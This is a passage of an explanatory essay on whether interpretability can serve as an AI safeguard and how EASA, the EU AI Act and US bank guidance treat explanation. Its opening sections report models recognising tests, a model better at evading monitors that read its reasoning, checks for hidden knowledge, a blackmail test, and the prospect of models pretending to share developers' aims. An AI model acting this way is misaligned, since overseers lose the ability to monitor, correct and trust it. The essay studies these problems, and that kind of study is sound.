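OpenAI required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and it monitors everything the model does in that use, including its reasoning text. OpenAI introduced these measures partly because the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. A few days after the release in September 2026, the company expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

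This kind of monitoring works only while people, or other models, can follow the reasoning text. Forkast, a news site, reports that the text had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra and that two AI safety researchers publicly raised concerns about this. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model reasoned at length, 41.1% of samples showed signs that it recognized it was being tested, according to Apollo Research. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only cases where recognition is linked to a particular choice.

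The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If reasoning text becomes less informative, developers will depend more on a model's actions and internal activity.

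Google DeepMind has been more sceptical of sparse autoencoders than Anthropic. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), its interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. On unfamiliar kinds of request, detectors based on autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

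The company has since put probes into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) describes how the company's researchers adapted them to detect misuse of Gemini, Google's main language model, after finding that earlier designs failed on very long inputs. This is run-time control, and it requires very little understanding of the model. A probe can flag a request as resembling known misuse without showing a person why. A company can therefore benefit from white-box access to a model without being able to explain much of what the model does.

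### Can interpretability be a safeguard?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an influential case for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He expected AI systems as capable as a large group of brilliant scientists as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people not to understand how they work. The essay compares the ideal tool to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and the flaws in its abilities. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

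Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that developers cannot rely on interpretability alone to detect deception. Nanda's main reason is that current tools capture only part of what a network does, so investigators may miss deception in the rest. Behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses, so Nanda recommends using both, along with other imperfect methods, in the hope that a deceptive model would not escape them all.

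The system cards of 2026 support Nanda on reliability. Anthropic's investigators found real faults and traced some to their causes, but they describe important results as preliminary, and a small error rate could greatly change their measurements of unspoken thoughts. The cards also support part of Amodei's case. A developer relying only on text would not have known about the missing attachment feature, or that the model might be considering graders it never mentioned.

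Cammarata's October 2026 essay challenges one reason for pessimism by estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Investigators who can interpret neurons directly do not need an autoencoder, and nobody can yet put a tight bound on an autoencoder's error across a whole model. This would shrink the missing part Nanda describes but not eliminate it, because the remaining neurons could matter and a plan to deceive may involve thousands of neurons that each look harmless.

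Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) begin *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey from November 2026, with the more basic question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behaviour-based training and testing cannot be trusted against failures such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they consider it unclear whether today's internal methods are good enough for those failures. They list the question of when such understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems, and false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation as one of its risks.

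Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that internal transparency is a basic requirement for any system meant to share human aims, because training that targets a model's outputs may leave a harmful internal process intact. Yet they warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model that fail under scrutiny, and cite research suggesting that several different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

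Requiring internal understanding for every kind of fault seems too strict. Developers can check a model's code by running it, and the result does not depend on whether the model recognizes the test. Internal evidence matters much more when the fault includes behaving differently under observation. Even then, developers have alternatives, such as building tests from real sessions or watching the model closely after a limited release.

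Investigators can also check a suspicious feature much more easily than they can confirm that there are none. They can test the feature by changing the input, steering the model or searching the training data, and a false alarm only loses them some time. To see whether Opus 4.6 had been hiding its knowledge on two sets of biology questions, Anthropic suppressed signs that the model recognized it was being tested. Its scores did not change. This is only mildly reassuring about those questions, because the same method left some signs of recognition in the blackmail test.

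The people who approve a release also see less and less of this evidence themselves. For Opus 4.8, Claude models chose which training episodes to examine, operated the interpretability tools and judged the descriptions of activations, much as AI now reviews AI-written code at Anthropic. No human team could read tens of thousands of episodes at 50 points each. But a fault that the investigating model shares with the model it examines could go unreported. People therefore need to test the investigating model too, for instance on models in which they have planted a fault.

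## Explanation as evidence in certification and law

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether they understand a language model well enough to release it. Regulators of aircraft makers and banks have had to decide who must understand a system and what evidence of that understanding to accept. A good way to examine their rules is to apply them to a system that is opaque but has passed extensive tests.

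### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. In March 2024, it published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes every decision. Level 2 systems can act by themselves, but a person oversees them and can override them at any time.

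EASA distinguishes between two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for the people who use a system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA expects them to become less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions as systems take on more of the work, so they need explanations that are brief and timely enough to use. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They need much more detail to relate a model's outputs to its inputs, find its limits and explain why it performs poorly in some situations.

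The paper sets nine objectives for developers under this second heading:

1. List everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise.
2. Work out what each of them needs. The explanations should at least clarify the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour.
3. Choose and document explanation methods that meet these needs.
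4. Design the system to indicate how much confidence its output deserves.
5. Have it monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for.
6. Have it monitor whether its outputs stay within the expected limits.
7. Have it monitor whether confidence stays high enough.
8. Record the results of this monitoring.
9. Record the data that people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and give them a way to retrieve it.

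Only the first three objectives deal directly with the reasons for a system's behaviour. The other six are mainly about monitoring and recording, which are possible even when a system is opaque. Suppose a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway. The recording would show investigators the camera image and the wrong answer, but not why the network gave it. They could still look for the cause by altering the recorded image and running the network again.

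The third objective leaves the choice of method open. For networks that process images, EASA's illustrative examples include pictures that strongly activate parts of the network and maps of influential pixels. The objective does not include a test of faithfulness, which is a serious gap because Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps can highlight a hospital tag even when the network does not rely on it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators offer no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

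Developers also have to reconsider their explanations when they change where a system is used or what it does. To use an approved model at a different airport, they can normally keep their list of people and needs, but have to check the explanation methods again. If they switch a model from detecting aircraft to detecting drones, all nine objectives apply again.

### How much EASA allows to remain unexplained

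EASA puts evidence of performance before explanation. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions the system will operate in, and that the model works on new data and under disturbances. EASA calls this learning assurance and considers explanation impractical without it. EASA wants the black box opened "as much as practicable" but accepts that this may not always be enough, in which case developers may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The stop rule that the warehouse programmers could put in front of their network is one such precaution.

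EASA's limits on machine learning depend on how much harm a component's failure could cause. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. For now, EASA does not accept machine learning in aircraft components at levels A or B, and it limits models trained without labelled examples to level D. It set these limits because it has little experience with such systems and because nobody has yet worked out how to show that they meet some of the most difficult objectives.

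More testing would hardly solve this problem at level A. Engineers generally aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. By the same calculation as for the warehouse network, showing this with 95% confidence from tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA reported in its May 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, rule-based and other symbolic AI, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. In a September overview for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed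 this issue as a proposal and wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

The overview also suggests that an AI tool used by engineers needs no approval of its own if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. By the same reasoning, mathematicians can accept an AI's proof once Lean has checked it. This reasoning does not help with a system that acts during a flight, when there may be no time to verify each output.

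According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the third issue, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless a failure could be catastrophic. The second issue allowed no reductions for components that contain machine learning. If the change remains, good results could partly make up for less scrutiny, much as the defenders of reliability want.

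Binding rules are also on the way. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that select job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. The network in Robbins's example, which rejects loan applications, would therefore be high-risk. Under the Act, the company that develops the network is the provider and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

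Before selling the system, the provider must write technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system", the main design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", and the test results. This kind of design reasoning was missing from MYCIN, and it will help a programmer who inherits the network. But a record of why the team chose its data and its type of network does not explain why the network rejects a particular applicant. The documentation must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters". It is unclear whether "parameters" means the facts about an applicant, such as income, or the network's weights, which nobody could describe one by one.

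Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that this requirement does not apply.

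Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system in use to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers should take into account the "available" interpretation tools when they interpret the output, but the article does not require the provider to supply any particular tool.

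Articles 13 and 14 therefore require understanding mainly from the bank's employees, not from the network's programmers. An employee can understand many of a system's limitations without knowing why it produces its outputs. For example, a provider can use tests alone to produce a table showing that the network makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants. Other limitations do not appear in such tables. Instructions based on the pneumonia networks' test results would not have warned doctors about asthma.

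A rejected applicant has a separate right under Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This may give banks a stronger reason to avoid opaque networks than Articles 13 and 14 do, because a bank that knows only the network's error rate will struggle to explain the decision to the applicant.

For credit scoring and most other uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, no outside body has to approve the system. The provider checks it against the requirements and declares that it complies. The provider therefore decides first what "sufficiently transparent" means, though an authority may disagree later. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, identifies open questions about how to apply the high-risk requirements and calls for more usable guidance.

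These requirements do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. These could specify how much transparency is enough, or repeat the Act's general wording.

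Article 108 of the EU AI Act requires EU aviation law to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, so EASA proposed specifications for aviation in 2025.

### How US banks check their models

American bank regulators have long supervised the models banks use to estimate risks. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the agencies expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

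The guidance covers statistical models and neural networks, including those that score loan applicants. It recommends that a bank validate a model before using it. Validators mainly examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data, and compare its outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors the model more closely.

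The agencies recognise that validators can't always evaluate the theory behind a model. For some models, they suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This wording allows benchmarking alone, which only requires running two models and comparing their answers. If a bank's network agrees with an older model about nearly all applicants, this is some evidence that the network is sound, but it does not show why the network gives its answers. The two models may also share a fault, as logistic regression and the pneumonia networks probably did with asthma.

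Banks often buy models from companies that keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still recommend that a bank understand such a model, including whether it is conceptually sound. Without the code, the bank must rely on the seller's documents and its own tests, so the agencies evidently do not think understanding always requires access to a model's inner workings.

The guidance puts more emphasis on who checks the model. It recommends "effective challenge", in which experts independent of the developers criticise the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. This resembles a comprehension audit, except that the experts examine the model rather than its developers' knowledge of it.

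The agencies do not enforce the guidance and will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so it would not cover the three-line rule. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

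### Approval for an opaque but well-tested system

None of the three texts clearly rules out every opaque system, but they differ in how much besides test results they require:

| Rules | People who need to understand the system | Could an opaque but well-tested system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Developers, authorities, investigators and crews | Possibly in less critical components, with explanation methods and other precautions, but not at levels A or B for now |
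| AI Act | Mainly the deployer's staff | Probably, if they can interpret its output and know its limits |
| US bank guidance | The bank's validators and the model's users | Yes, if the bank is satisfied with benchmarking and actual results |

These answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on how much understanding Articles 13 and 14 require, and EASA has not finished its rules. The differences make some sense. A bank can compare thousands of predictions with actual repayments and stop using a bad model after losing some money, but an aircraft maker cannot learn about catastrophic failures this way.

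*Explainable AI* (2026) argues for certifying systems by explanation as well as performance. It warns that certifiers who rely on performance alone may not know where a system stops being valid, how it fails or who is liable when it does. The wet floor and asthma examples show that the first two concerns are well founded. But the paper presents its scheme only as a possible framework, and an unfaithful explanation could make certifiers more confident without making the system safer.

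The vague wording of all three texts has an advantage. If EASA had required maps of influential pixels in 2024, developers might now have to produce them even where they are misleading. But vague wording could also let two companies give very different amounts of explanation for the same kind of system and both claim to comply.

The European and American rules differ most for language models. If a European bank used one to score loan applicants after December 2027, Articles 13 and 14 would apply just as they would to a small network. An American bank that did the same would still have to obey lending laws, but the April guidance would give it no instructions for validating the model.
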